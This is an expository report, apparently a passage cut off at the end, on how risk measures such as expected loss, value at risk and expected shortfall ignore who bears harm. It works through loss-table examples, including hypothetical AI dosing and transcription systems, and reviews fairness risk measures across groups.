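# Risk measures that ignore who bears the harm, and distribution-sensitive alternatives

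## What a risk measure is and what law invariance means

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against bad years, insurers use them to set premiums, and safety regulators use them to compare one dam, drug or reactor with another. Evaluators of AI systems do the same when they report an average error rate or an expected number of deaths. A single number makes options easy to rank, but most risk measures leave out who suffers the loss. A hazard that exposes a thousand people to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death has the same expected number of deaths as a hazard that is certain to kill one particular person.

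Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed measures that depend on how harm is distributed across people. Some give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. Others penalize gaps between groups or between individuals' chances. A small example in which every quantity can be calculated by hand helps show where these measures differ from the standard ones.

### The loss table

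Ana owns a house on the low bank of a river, and Ben farms the slope above it. Next year will be either wet or dry, with probability one half each. A wet year floods Ana's ground floor and spoils some of Ben's crop. A dry year costs Ana nothing and Ben a good deal. In thousands of dollars:

| | Wet year (probability ½) | Dry year (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

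A loss table has a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, meaning each way events may turn out. Each cell holds that person's loss in that state. A row shows one person's possible losses before anyone knows which state will occur, and a column shows what each person has lost once a particular state has occurred.

Welfare economists work with the same object, but their cells hold how well off people are. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, call a column a "distribution", a row with its probabilities a "prospect", and the whole table with its probabilities a "lottery". From here on, this report instead uses "distribution" in the statistical sense of a list of values and their probabilities, with no names attached.

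Finance usually starts from the bottom row. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) sets out the standard model, in which a portfolio contains several risky positions and its loss is the sum of their losses. The sum is the right measure for a bank because the bank owns every position, so a gain on one offsets a loss on another. Ana and Ben do not pool their gains and losses, so this reason for using the sum does not apply to them.

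### Expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall

Expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. The expected total loss is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and the expected loss is 4 each for Ana and Ben.

Value at risk, or VaR, is a threshold. At level $\alpha$ it is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}.$$

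At the 50% level, the total has a value at risk of 6, because the loss is 6 or less in the dry year, which has probability one half. At any higher level, it is 10. Ana's value at risk at the 50% level is 0, and it would still be 0 if the flood cost her 800 instead of 8, because value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, count this among the measure's serious deficiencies, but note that value at risk was still the industry standard.

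Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. Over the worst half of cases it is 10 for the total, 8 for Ana and 6 for Ben. The calculation takes more care when the share cuts through a state. Take the worst three quarters. The wet year supplies half of the probability and the dry year has to supply another quarter, so the total's expected shortfall is

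$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac14 \times 6}{\tfrac34} \approx 8.67.$$

A cruder method averages every loss at or above the value at risk. Here that would count both years in full and give 8. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) showed that this cruder average can jump when the chosen share changes slightly, and that it can make a combined risk look larger than the sum of its parts. They also proved that expected shortfall, with the split done properly, equals CVaR.

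There is a second route to the same number, which Rockafellar and Uryasev found and which Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, explain in terms of money paid in advance:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \min_m \left\{ m + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, E[\max(L-m,\,0)] \right\}.$$

Someone sets aside a reserve $m$ now, and any loss beyond $m$ counts at a higher rate. For the worst three quarters ($\alpha = 0.25$), the best reserve against the total is 6, which leaves an excess of 4 in the wet year. The result is 6 + (½ × 4)/¾, which again comes to 8.67. The formula is popular because a computer can search over decisions and $m$ together, estimating the average from sampled scenarios.

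Real applications look much further into the tail. International banking rules set the level at 97.5%, so that expected shortfall covers the worst 2.5% of cases, as Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, report. For the river, the 50% level is enough:

| | Expected loss | Value at risk, 50% level | Expected shortfall, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 8 |
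| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 10 |

### Coherent risk measures

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four axioms that a good risk measure should satisfy, and calls a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them. Here $\rho(L)$ denotes the risk of a loss $L$, which can be read as the capital someone should hold against that loss.

- Monotonicity: if $L_1 \le L_2$ in every state, then $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$. A loss that is never larger is never riskier.
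- Translation invariance: $\rho(L - a) = \rho(L) - a$. A certain refund of $a$ lowers the required capital by exactly $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(hL) = h\,\rho(L)$ for $h \ge 0$. Doubling the stake doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$. Putting two risks together creates no extra risk.

Expected loss and expected shortfall satisfy all four. Value at risk fails subadditivity, as the table shows. At the 50% level, value at risk is 0 for Ana and 2 for Ben, which sum to 2, but it is 6 for their combined loss. A regulator who used this rule to set their reserves separately would collect 2 from a pair who together lose at least 6 in any weather.

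Two of the axioms have critics. Positive homogeneity implies that a position a regulator finds acceptable stays acceptable at a million times the size, which Föllmer and Weber find questionable. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which still reward diversification but drop the scaling rule. Rau-Bredow disputes subadditivity in *Bigger is not Always Safer*, arguing that bank mergers can create extra risk, for instance by spreading contagion where banks have lent to one another. Part of the argument concerns who bears the loss, which none of the four axioms mentions. Rau-Bredow traces how a merger affects depositors, creditors, bank owners and the deposit insurance scheme.

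### Law invariance

"Law" is an older word for a probability distribution. A risk measure is law-invariant if it gives two losses the same number whenever they have the same distribution:

$$P(L_1 \le \ell) = P(L_2 \le \ell) \text{ for every } \ell \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(L_1) = \rho(L_2).$$

Suppose Ana instead lost nothing in a wet year and 8 in a dry one. The years are equally likely, so her loss has the same distribution as before, an even chance of 8 or 0, and her expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall do not change. Ben's losses also stay the same, but the total becomes 2 in the wet year and 14 in the dry one, and its expected shortfall over the worst half rises from 10 to 14. Law invariance applies to one loss at a time, so it does not guarantee that the risk of the total stays the same when Ana's losses fall in different years.

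A coherent measure need not be law-invariant. Acerbi and Tasche discuss one that is not, the worst conditional expectation, which is the highest average loss over any event whose probability exceeds a given share. If that share is one half, the only event in the original table that qualifies is "wet or dry", so the measure gives the total its plain average of 8. Adding a coin toss that affects nobody splits the two states into four equally likely ones. Any three of these form an event with probability ¾, and the worst three (two wet, one dry) average 8.67. The total has the same distribution as before, but its measured risk is higher because the states are described in finer detail. Acerbi and Tasche consider the measure useful only in theory, since computing it requires the whole underlying set of states and not just the losses.

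That complaint points to the main reason for wanting law invariance. Emmer and colleagues note that a measure that depends only on the distribution can be estimated from observed losses, with no further information such as stress scenarios. To estimate expected shortfall, an analyst sorts the recorded losses and averages a chosen percentage of them from the worst end. Acerbi and Tasche proved that with enough independent records this average converges to the true value. An analyst with a long list of yearly loss totals for the river needs neither the weather records nor the names of the people who lost money, so the same property that reduces the data needed also makes the measure ignore who bears the harm.

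Law invariance also has theoretical attractions. It would be odd to call one loss safer than another if the first is at least as likely as the second to exceed any given threshold. Shen and colleagues show that, given a rich enough set of states, among monotonic measures the law-invariant ones are exactly those that never rank losses this way. Decision theorists call law invariance probabilistic sophistication. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent, law-invariant measure can be built from expected shortfall, which helps explain why expected shortfall appears so often outside finance. According to Föllmer and Weber, most of the literature on risk measures assumes law invariance.

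Even in finance, assuming law invariance can be a mistake, because it presupposes a probability model that may be wrong. Shen and colleagues recall that before the 2008 crisis, doubtful models of mortgage defaults led firms to underestimate losses on mortgage-backed securities and hold too little capital. They propose requiring law invariance only among losses whose probabilities are well established, such as those on an ordinary property insurance portfolio, and not for a stock with a short trading history.

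Market prices are a different kind of exception. Two contracts that pay 8, one in a wet year and the other in a dry year, can have the same distribution, but buyers may well pay more for the one that pays when they are short of money. Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2021), in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*, explain that prices in an idealized market are law-invariant only under an adjusted set of probabilities. These match the real probabilities only if every asset has the same expected return. So even when one owner bears all the losses, the state in which a loss occurs can matter as well as its size and probability.

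### Anonymity, and what the loss varies over

Ethics has a rule that looks much like law invariance, but it applies to well-being instead of losses. Well-being is how well a person's life is going for that person. Theories usually say it consists of happiness, satisfied preferences or the capability to do valuable things, and McCarthy and colleagues build their framework to be neutral between these theories. A social welfare function ranks outcomes by combining the well-being levels of all the people in them. The simplest one adds the levels up.

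Anonymity is the requirement that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) credits the formal version to Diamond, who applied it to generations in 1965 as a principle of equal treatment. Anonymity alone is very weak, since a function that gives every outcome the same value satisfies it. Economists therefore pair it with a Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Pairwise swaps can produce every rearrangement of a finite population, but for infinite populations, *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) considers whether the rule should also cover rearrangements of infinitely many people at once.

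Anonymity requires indifference to swapping people's final levels of well-being, but not to swapping their losses. Suppose Ana starts with a well-being of 10 and Ben with 30, and each thousand dollars lost lowers either person's well-being by one unit. In the wet year Ana loses $8,000 and Ben loses $2,000, which leaves Ana at 2 and Ben at 28. Under anonymity, this outcome ranks equal to one with Ana at 28 and Ben at 2. If the losses were swapped instead, Ana would finish at 8 and Ben at 22, and anonymity does not require ranking that outcome equal to the wet year. A function that adds up well-being ranks them equally, since both total 30. A prioritarian function, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, ranks the outcome with swapped losses higher. Impartiality alone therefore does not justify treating a loss to Ana and an equal loss to Ben as interchangeable.

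When law invariance and anonymity both apply to losses, a rule can also satisfy one without the other. A rule that adds twice Ana's expected loss to Ben's expected loss depends only on each person's own distribution, but it gives Ana's losses more weight. Reporting only the total loss in the wet year treats Ana and Ben alike, but it is not law-invariant because it singles out one of two equally likely years.

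Formally, though, the two rules are closely related. If we draw one of the two people at random, that person's wet-year loss is a random quantity with an even chance of being 8 or 2. Its distribution stays the same if Ana and Ben trade losses. For a finite population with equal weights, indifference to swapping people's losses is the same as law invariance, with people in place of states.

Law invariance is relative to what the loss varies over. In banking, the loss varies over states of the world. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) describes the same measures applied to a statistical model's errors across individuals, where they can limit the worst errors even if nobody knows which individuals belong to which group. The loss can also vary over groups. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) treats each group's average loss as one value of a random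 variable. The formula for expected shortfall is the same in all these settings, but "the worst half" may mean half of the years, people or groups.

A loss table varies across both people and years, so the order of the calculation matters too. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) works along the rows first, computing each unit's own risk and then applying an outer risk measure across the units. If the inner step averages over years and the outer step takes the larger of the two people's figures, the answer is 4, because Ana and Ben both average 4. Working down the columns first gives 7, the average of the larger individual loss in the wet year (8) and in the dry year (6). The paper also proves that the two-step measure is law-invariant if the inner measures are, so reversing Ana's row leaves the 4 unchanged. The column-first figure drops from 7 to 5 because Ana's bad year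 now coincides with Ben's.

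## How totals and averages conceal who is harmed

The river table covers two people and two years, so a reader can take in every cell. A loss table for a thousand people is too large to print or compare directly, so assessors shrink it in several steps, each of which discards different information. They drop names, add losses across people, summarize across states of the world, and convert different kinds of harm into one unit.

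### Four deployments with ten expected deaths

Suppose a health service is considering four ways to deploy an AI system that sets insulin doses for 1,000 patients. A patient's loss is 1 if the system kills them and 0 otherwise.

- Deployment A makes rare, random errors. Every patient runs a 1% risk of death, independently of the others.
- Deployment B misreads an old type of glucose sensor. Ten patients wear one, the service has their names, and all ten will certainly die.
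- Deployment C relies on a single remote update. There is a 1% chance that the update is faulty, in which case all 1,000 die.
- Deployment D handles kidney disease badly. Fifty patients have it, and each of them runs an independent 20% risk. The other 950 run no risk.

Each deployment has ten expected deaths and an average risk of 1% per patient. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) observes that safety policies are commonly judged by these two figures, expected lives saved and average risk of death, and that neither shows how the risk is distributed. Keeney made the same complaint in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980).

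### Dropping identities

The pooled distribution records only whether a randomly drawn patient dies in a randomly drawn state of the world. In A, any patient drawn has a 1% chance of death. In B, the chance of drawing one of the ten sensor wearers is 10/1,000, and they always die. In C, any patient drawn dies in 1% of states. In D, the chance of drawing a kidney patient is 5%, and a kidney patient has a 20% chance of death, which gives 1% overall. In all four deployments, therefore, the pooled distribution is a loss of 1 with probability 0.01 and a loss of 0 with probability 0.99.

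A law-invariant measure of that distribution must give all four the same number. The expected loss is 0.01 for each. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% of draws is 0.2 for each, because deaths make up one fifth of those draws. Over the worst 1%, it is 1 for each. The four tails are identical, so giving the tail more weight does not distinguish them.

The service can drop names and still keep more information than this. If it sorts its patients by individual risk, the list for D has fifty entries at 20% and 950 at zero, which shows how concentrated the risk is. But the list leaves out everything else about the fifty, such as that they were already seriously ill. Gajdos and colleagues limit their analysis to what they call homogeneous societies, where people differ in no relevant way except their exposure to the risk. They accept that this is inappropriate when, for example, society cares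 about spreading risk across families or neighborhoods.

### Adding up across people

Instead of pooling, many assessments add up each column of the loss table to get the total deaths in each state. This keeps some of the information that pooling loses. The total is always 10 in B, and either 0 or 1,000 in C. In A and D it varies around 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 in A and 2.8 in D.

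Adding up the risks, however, hides how they are distributed among patients. Suppose the service changed B so that a lottery chose the ten victims from all 1,000 patients. Each patient's risk would become 1%, but exactly ten people would still die, so any measure of the total would stay the same.

Gajdos and colleagues give a less artificial case. A country has 100 people, 50 in each of two cities. A hurricane will strike with probability $x$, and it is equally likely to hit either city and kill everyone there. The government can protect the first city completely, protect the second completely, or split its budget and halve the risk in both. Under all three policies, 50 people die with probability $x/2$ and otherwise nobody dies. Protecting one city completely leaves half the population with a risk of $x/2$ and the rest with none, while splitting the budget gives everybody a risk of $x/4$.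 Gajdos and colleagues consider the split fairer, although the distribution of total deaths is the same.

Keeping the rows and discarding the columns loses different information, namely whether the patients die together. A and C give every patient the same 1% risk, but in C either all the patients die or none do. Another of their examples has the same structure. A boat is sinking with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots, so that exactly two passengers die, or put all four in the lifeboat and accept an even chance that it sinks and they all die. Each passenger's risk of death is one half either way.

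A third example, set in a factory, shows that reporting both each person's risk and the distribution of total deaths can still leave out who might die alone. The day has four shifts, and each shift has a one-in-eight chance of an accident that kills everyone present, with at most one accident a day. Worker 1 covers the first two shifts, worker 2 the third and worker 3 the fourth. Workers 4 and 5 always work together, for two shifts. If they take the last two, only worker 1 can die alone, with probability ¼. If they take the first two, only workers 2 and 3 can die alone, each with probability ⅛. Every worker's overall risk is the same under both rosters, and so are the chances of one death and of three.

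Gajdos and colleagues think a society may reasonably care about this difference, though they note that attitudes vary between cultures. They propose recording, for each person and each number $k$, the probability that the person dies in an event that kills exactly $k$ people. For 1,000 patients, this gives a table with a million entries, which is enough to calculate both each person's risk and the distribution of the total number of deaths.

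### Summarizing across states

The next step reduces the distribution of total deaths to one number. The expected value is 10 for all four deployments, so an assessor who wants to tell them apart might use expected shortfall at the 95% level, which is the average number of deaths in the worst 5% of cases.

For B it is 10. For C, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 1% in which everyone dies and another 4% in which nobody does:

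$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.04 \times 0}{0.05} = 200.$$

In A, the total follows a binomial distribution with 1,000 trials, and its value at risk is 15. The expected excess over 15 is about 0.10, so the reserve formula for expected shortfall gives 15 + 0.10/0.05, or about 17. D has only 50 trials, and its value at risk is also 15, but the expected excess is about 0.055, so expected shortfall is about 16.

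| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average risk per patient | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Highest individual risk | 1% | 100% | 1% | 20% |
| Value at risk of total deaths, 95% level | 15 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Expected shortfall of total deaths, 95% level | 17 | 10 | 200 | 16 |

Expected shortfall distinguishes between the four deployments and ranks B best. B kills ten people whose names are on file, but it looks safest by this measure because its death toll is certain.

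Changing the level of expected shortfall would not change B's position. B scores exactly 10, and no deployment can score lower, because the average over the worst cases is never lower than the average over all cases, which is 10 for every deployment. The same result holds for coherent, law-invariant measures, since they can be built from expected shortfall.

The general version uses the convex order, a way of comparing how spread out two losses are. A loss $Y$ is less spread out than a loss $X$ with the same mean if $E[\psi(Y)] \le E[\psi(X)]$ for every convex function $\psi$. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) lists several families of measures that never rate the less spread-out loss as riskier, including law-invariant coherent measures. No loss is less spread out than a constant one such as B, so all of these measures rank B best or, like expected loss, equal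 best. A weaker condition is enough for this ranking. *Risk-insurance parity* (2025) calls it weak risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over an uncertain one with the same mean. Value at risk fails even this condition. At the 95% level, it ranks C best, with a score of zero, because the catastrophe lies beyond the threshold.

The same ordering puts D second, A third and C last. D ranks above A because, as Keeney proved, sharing independent risks more equally makes the total more variable. A ranks above C because, with everyone's risk fixed, the total is most variable when all the deaths coincide. A rule that compared people's chances would instead put A and C ahead of B and D, and one that compared people's outcomes could favor C, where everyone has the same outcome.

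An assessor often does not know how failures are connected. If the service knows only that each patient runs a 1% risk, the case could be A, C or the lottery for ten victims, and the expected shortfall of total deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 200. For B, the expected shortfall is known. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When the expected number of deaths is fixed and the connections between deaths are unknown, one division of risk is at least as equal as another if and only if it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows. A planner who dislikes uncertainty about the total therefore has a reason to concentrate risk on a few people, even when nobody knows whether the individual risks are independent.

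Researchers disagree about whether a measure of deaths should penalize spread in the number killed. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* defends doing so for physics experiments that carry a tiny chance of worldwide disaster, arguing that $N$ deaths are at least $N$ times as bad for society as one. The survey evidence is mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* describes a comparison between losing one unidentified member of a population of $N$ for certain and exposing all $N$ to independent risks of $1/N$. The results suggested that most people were averse to catastrophe, which in Keeney's analysis means preferring the certain death. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed a wider set of studies and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. The case for penalizing spread is weaker for death tolls than for a bank's losses, because a single large loss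 can bankrupt the bank.

### Converting unlike harms into one unit

An assessor can add up deaths without converting them into another unit. But a real dosing system would also cause injuries, wasted appointments and legal costs, and to get a single total the assessor has to convert all the harms, including deaths, into a common unit, usually money. If the assessor values a death at $10 million, one death counts the same as a loss of $10,000 for each of 1,000 people, and the total no longer shows which of these happened.

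A recent metric for deployed language models limits this kind of conversion. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, score a deployment by the utility it delivers minus its costs. The costs include computing, retries, human review and the expected damage from failures:

$$C = C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_k p_k L_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability per request of a failure of type $k$, and $L_k$ is the damage it does. The sum includes only failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error. It excludes severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data, because adding a severity score to a sum of money would give a number with "no meaningful unit". Each of these failures has its own upper limit on $p_k$, and no amount of utility can compensate for exceeding it.

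Separate ceilings stop a health service from trading deaths against saved staff time. They don't account for who dies, because the formula has no index for people. If each of the 1,000 patients sends the dosing system one request, the probability of a fatal error per request is 1% in deployments A, B, C and D, so all four pass or fail any given ceiling together.

### Two orders of aggregation in systemic risk

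Financial regulators faced a related problem after the 2008 crisis in measuring systemic risk, the danger that a financial system fails as a whole, often because one bank's losses bring down others. Here the loss table has a row for each bank, and proposed measures differ over whether to combine the banks before or after assessing risk.

Combining first means applying an aggregation rule to each column and then an ordinary risk measure to the results. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi showed in 2013 that every systemic measure satisfying certain axioms has this form, according to *Estimation of Systemic Shortfall Risk Measure using Stochastic Algorithms* (2022). In *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015), Biagini, Fouque and colleagues consider a plain sum unsuitable for a banking system, because separate banks, like Ana and Ben, do not cover each other's losses.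 They also point out that if a plain sum were suitable, regulators could have kept checking banks one at a time, because subadditivity would make those checks cautious enough. Other rules add up only losses, or model how unpaid debts spread from bank to bank.

Biagini and colleagues also consider adding capital to each institution before combining. In the river example, suppose a regulator wants enough money set aside to cover every loss in either year. A single pot for the total needs 10, the wet-year figure. Separate reserves need 14, with 8 for Ana and 6 for Ben, because neither can draw on the other's money. A fund that pays out once the weather is known needs only 10. It gives Ana 8 and Ben 2 in a wet year, and Ben 6 in a dry one, with 4 left over. The plain sum is therefore an appropriate basis when someone can actually move money to whoever needs it. Biagini and colleagues reach the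 same conclusion for a lender of last resort with unrestricted freedom to do so.

Of these figures, only the separate reserves show who is exposed. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) goes further and defines the risk as the whole set of acceptable capital allocations rather than a single number. For the river, that set contains every pair of reserves with at least 8 for Ana and at least 6 for Ben. A follow-up, *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures* (Biagini, Fouque and colleagues, 2019), examines how to divide a given total among the banks fairly from each bank's point of view. The total is divided only among institutions, so the customers who would suffer from a failure are not counted separately.

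The other order assesses each party first. For the dosing system, the inner step finds each patient's risk of death and the outer step combines the 1,000 results. If the outer step is an average, all four deployments tie again at 1%. If it is expected shortfall over the 1% of patients at highest risk, A and C score 1%, D scores 20% and B scores 100%. B now ranks last, although every spread-averse measure of the total ranks it first or equal first. This order also misses some differences, since it scores A and C the same even though their totals have expected shortfalls of 17 and 200.

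*Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* tests the second order on a simulated relief operation, in which five depots share a limited stock of supplies before a disaster strikes at a random place. It averages the depots' risks and adds a penalty for depots whose risk is above that average. With 100 disaster scenarios, minimizing the plain average produced risks from 8.55 to 17.16, with a mean of 13.74. With the penalty, all five depots had a risk of 13.79. Equalizing the risks raised the average by less than half a percent, but the test used a small artificial map where every depot faced the same unit costs for shortages and surpluses. Assessing each party first also lets the parties report their risk without handing over confidential records.

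### Questions that a total answers

Some questions are about the total. A hospital preparing for failures of the dosing system needs to know how many emergency patients could arrive at once, but not who they are. Individual risks would mislead it, because each patient faces the same risk in A and C, yet only C could realistically send in 1,000 people on the same day. Biagini and colleagues defend combining first on similar grounds when the purpose is a rescue fund that repairs damage after the event. The hospital must still choose carefully how to summarize the total. Suppose each patient who would otherwise die needs one bed. If the hospital prepares enough beds to suffice with 95% probability, it will prepare 15 for A and none for C.

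The simplest total also has a moral defense. Someone who thinks each death is equally bad, whoever dies and whoever else dies with them, will regard the tie at ten expected deaths as correct. Gajdos and colleagues concede that, in the lifeboat case, a society with no view about shared fates should be indifferent between drawing lots and loading all four passengers. On this view, expected shortfall of the total is wrong to favor B for a certainty that does not reduce expected deaths.

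The defense does not justify using a capacity estimate for a different decision. The hospital can use B's expected shortfall of 10 to decide how many beds to prepare. But if the health service treats that figure as a safety score and chooses B because 10 is lower than 17, ten patients it could have named will die, and the expected number of deaths will be no lower.

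## Risk measures applied across groups

Assessing each patient before combining the results shows when a deployment concentrates its harm on a few people, but it requires knowing every patient's individual risk. Evaluators rarely know those risks, because a test usually gives them one right or wrong answer per person. They can estimate a group's error rate much more reliably by averaging over its members. Williamson and Menon apply risk measures to these group averages.

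### Scoring a set of subgroup risks

Suppose a city is choosing between two systems that transcribe emergency calls, and the calls are split equally among five languages. The uneven system makes a serious error in 22% of Tigrinya calls and 2% of calls in the other four languages. The even system makes a serious error in 7% of calls in every language. The uneven system has the lower average rate of serious errors, 6% against 7%.

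A group's subgroup risk $L_g$ is the average loss among its members. The random variable $L$ equals $L_g$ with probability $\pi_g$, the share of the population in group $g$. The construction applies a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ to $L$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected value, the result is the ordinary error rate, so standard evaluation is a special case. Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same subgroup risk. Demographic parity, another definition of fairness, requires a model to give each group the same mix of predictions, whether or not they are correct.

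They call $\mathcal{R}$ a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms. Four of them carry over from finance, with groups in place of states: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance. Positive homogeneity is useful here because it stops a change of units from changing which model scores best. The other three are:

- Convexity: the score of a blend of two sets of subgroup risks is no higher than the same blend of their scores. Together with monotonicity, this keeps training tractable, because a convex loss then gives a convex overall objective.
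- Lower semicontinuity: if a series of sets of subgroup risks all score at most $C$ and approach a limit, the limit also scores at most $C$. This is a technical condition.
- Aversity: the score is higher than the average unless all groups have the same risk.

Convexity and positive homogeneity together imply subadditivity, so every fairness risk measure is also coherent in the financial sense. The aversity axiom adds the fairness requirement. The plain average satisfies the other six axioms but not aversity.

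A theorem of Rockafellar and Uryasev splits any such score into the average and a penalty for differences between groups:

$$\mathcal{R}(L) = E(L) + \mathcal{D}(L).$$

The penalty $\mathcal{D}$ is zero when all groups have the same risk and positive otherwise. The theorem also shows that the score is monotonic exactly when $\mathcal{D}(L) \le \max L - E(L)$ for every $L$, that is, when the score never exceeds the worst group's risk.

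### Expected shortfall over groups

The main example in Williamson and Menon is expected shortfall, for which the reserve formula becomes

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \min_m \left\{ m + \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_g \pi_g \max(L_g - m,\, 0) \right\}.$$

This is the average risk in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of groups, counted by weight. (The paper's closed form for equally weighted groups conflicts with this formula because it averages the worst $\alpha$ share instead.) With $\alpha = 0.6$, the tail is the worst 40%. For the uneven system, the best $m$ is 2, and the score is 2 + (0.2 × 20)/0.4 = 12. This is the average of Tigrinya's 22 and another language's 2, and it equals a mean of 6 plus a penalty of 6.

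| Error rate, % | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all groups | 6 | 7 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 80% | 7 | 7 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 40% | 12 | 7 |
| Worst group | 22 | 7 |

The systems tie when the tail covers 80% of the groups, and the even system scores better with any narrower tail. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the score approaches the average. When the groups are weighted equally, Williamson and Menon connect this limit to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the score approaches the worst group's risk, which they connect to John Rawls's maximin principle. The connection to Rawls is loose because he gives priority to the worst-off people, who may not be the group with the most errors.

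Expected shortfall is also the highest average risk that can result from changing the mix of users, if no group's weight can be multiplied by more than $1/(1-\alpha)$. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation. With a 40% tail the limit is 2.5, so Tigrinya's weight can rise from 20% to 50%, and the average becomes ½ × 22 + ½ × 2 = 12. A city that expects more Tigrinya-speaking callers therefore has a reason to look at this number, even if it does not care about fairness.

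### Which group is worst off

Law invariance is one of the seven axioms, so a fairness risk measure reflects inequality between groups of equal weight but not which group has the high risk. Suppose most of the city's Tigrinya speakers know no other language, while nearly all its Dutch speakers can repeat themselves in English. If the uneven system failed on 22% of Dutch calls instead of 22% of Tigrinya calls, every score in the table would stay the same.

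Williamson and Menon consider this clearly desirable in a measure of fairness. It stops an assessor from favoring a group by name. But groups with equal error rates can suffer unequal harm, and the measure reflects that difference only if someone has already included it in the loss, for instance by counting an error as more serious when the caller cannot switch languages.

Another way to account for which group is harmed is to replace population shares with chosen weights, which Williamson and Menon allow. Suppose the city gives Tigrinya a weight of 0.6 and each other language 0.1. If the 22% error rate falls on Tigrinya, the weighted average is 14 and the expected shortfall over the worst 40% is 22. If it falls on Dutch, the figures are 4 and 7. The measure is still law-invariant, but swapping error rates between groups with different weights now changes the distribution. The weights don't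 affect the worst-group score, which is 22 in both cases, as long as every weight is positive.

Weighting groups by population share is a choice, and it disadvantages small groups. If Tigrinya speakers made only 1% of calls, the uneven system's expected shortfall over the worst 40% would be 2 + (0.01 × 20)/0.4 = 2.5, and the city would prefer that system to the even one. A small group's risk counts in full only if the tail is no wider than the group's weight.

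### Training for the worst groups

The same scores can serve as training objectives. Developers normally train a model to minimize its average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust training instead minimizes the highest average loss over a set of possible reweightings of that data. The best-known version for groups is Group DRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues in 2020. As Atbir and colleagues describe it, Group DRO minimizes the highest subgroup risk and adds a term for the expected gap between performance on training data and on new data. This gap matters most for small groups, because low loss on a handful of training examples is weak evidence of low loss on new people. Atbir and colleagues derive upper limits that hold with a chosen probability on the true expected shortfall over groups, and train a model by minimizing such a limit.

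Williamson and Menon tested expected shortfall on an artificial dataset and on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the groups. They trained linear models with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, using 100 random training-test splits. As $\alpha$ rose, the gap between the groups' true positive rates narrowed and overall accuracy fell. The results were about as good as those of an existing method that imposes fairness as a constraint. The test was small, and with only two groups it gave little evidence about the choice between a narrow and a wide tail.

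### The levelling-down objection

A smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods reach equality by levelling down, which means making the better-off groups, or even every group, worse off. Derek Parfit raised an earlier form of this objection in moral philosophy against the view that equality is good in itself. On that view, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody.

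Suppose the city could also buy a Dutch-favoring system, with an error rate of 2% for Dutch and 7% for the other four languages. Replacing it with the even system would harm Dutch callers and help no one, so a good measure should not give the even system a better score. In the table, lower scores are better.

| Score | Dutch-favoring system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between a group and the average | 4 | 0 |
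| Average plus one standard deviation | 8 | 7 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 40% | 7 | 7 |
| Half average, half expected shortfall | 6.5 | 7 |

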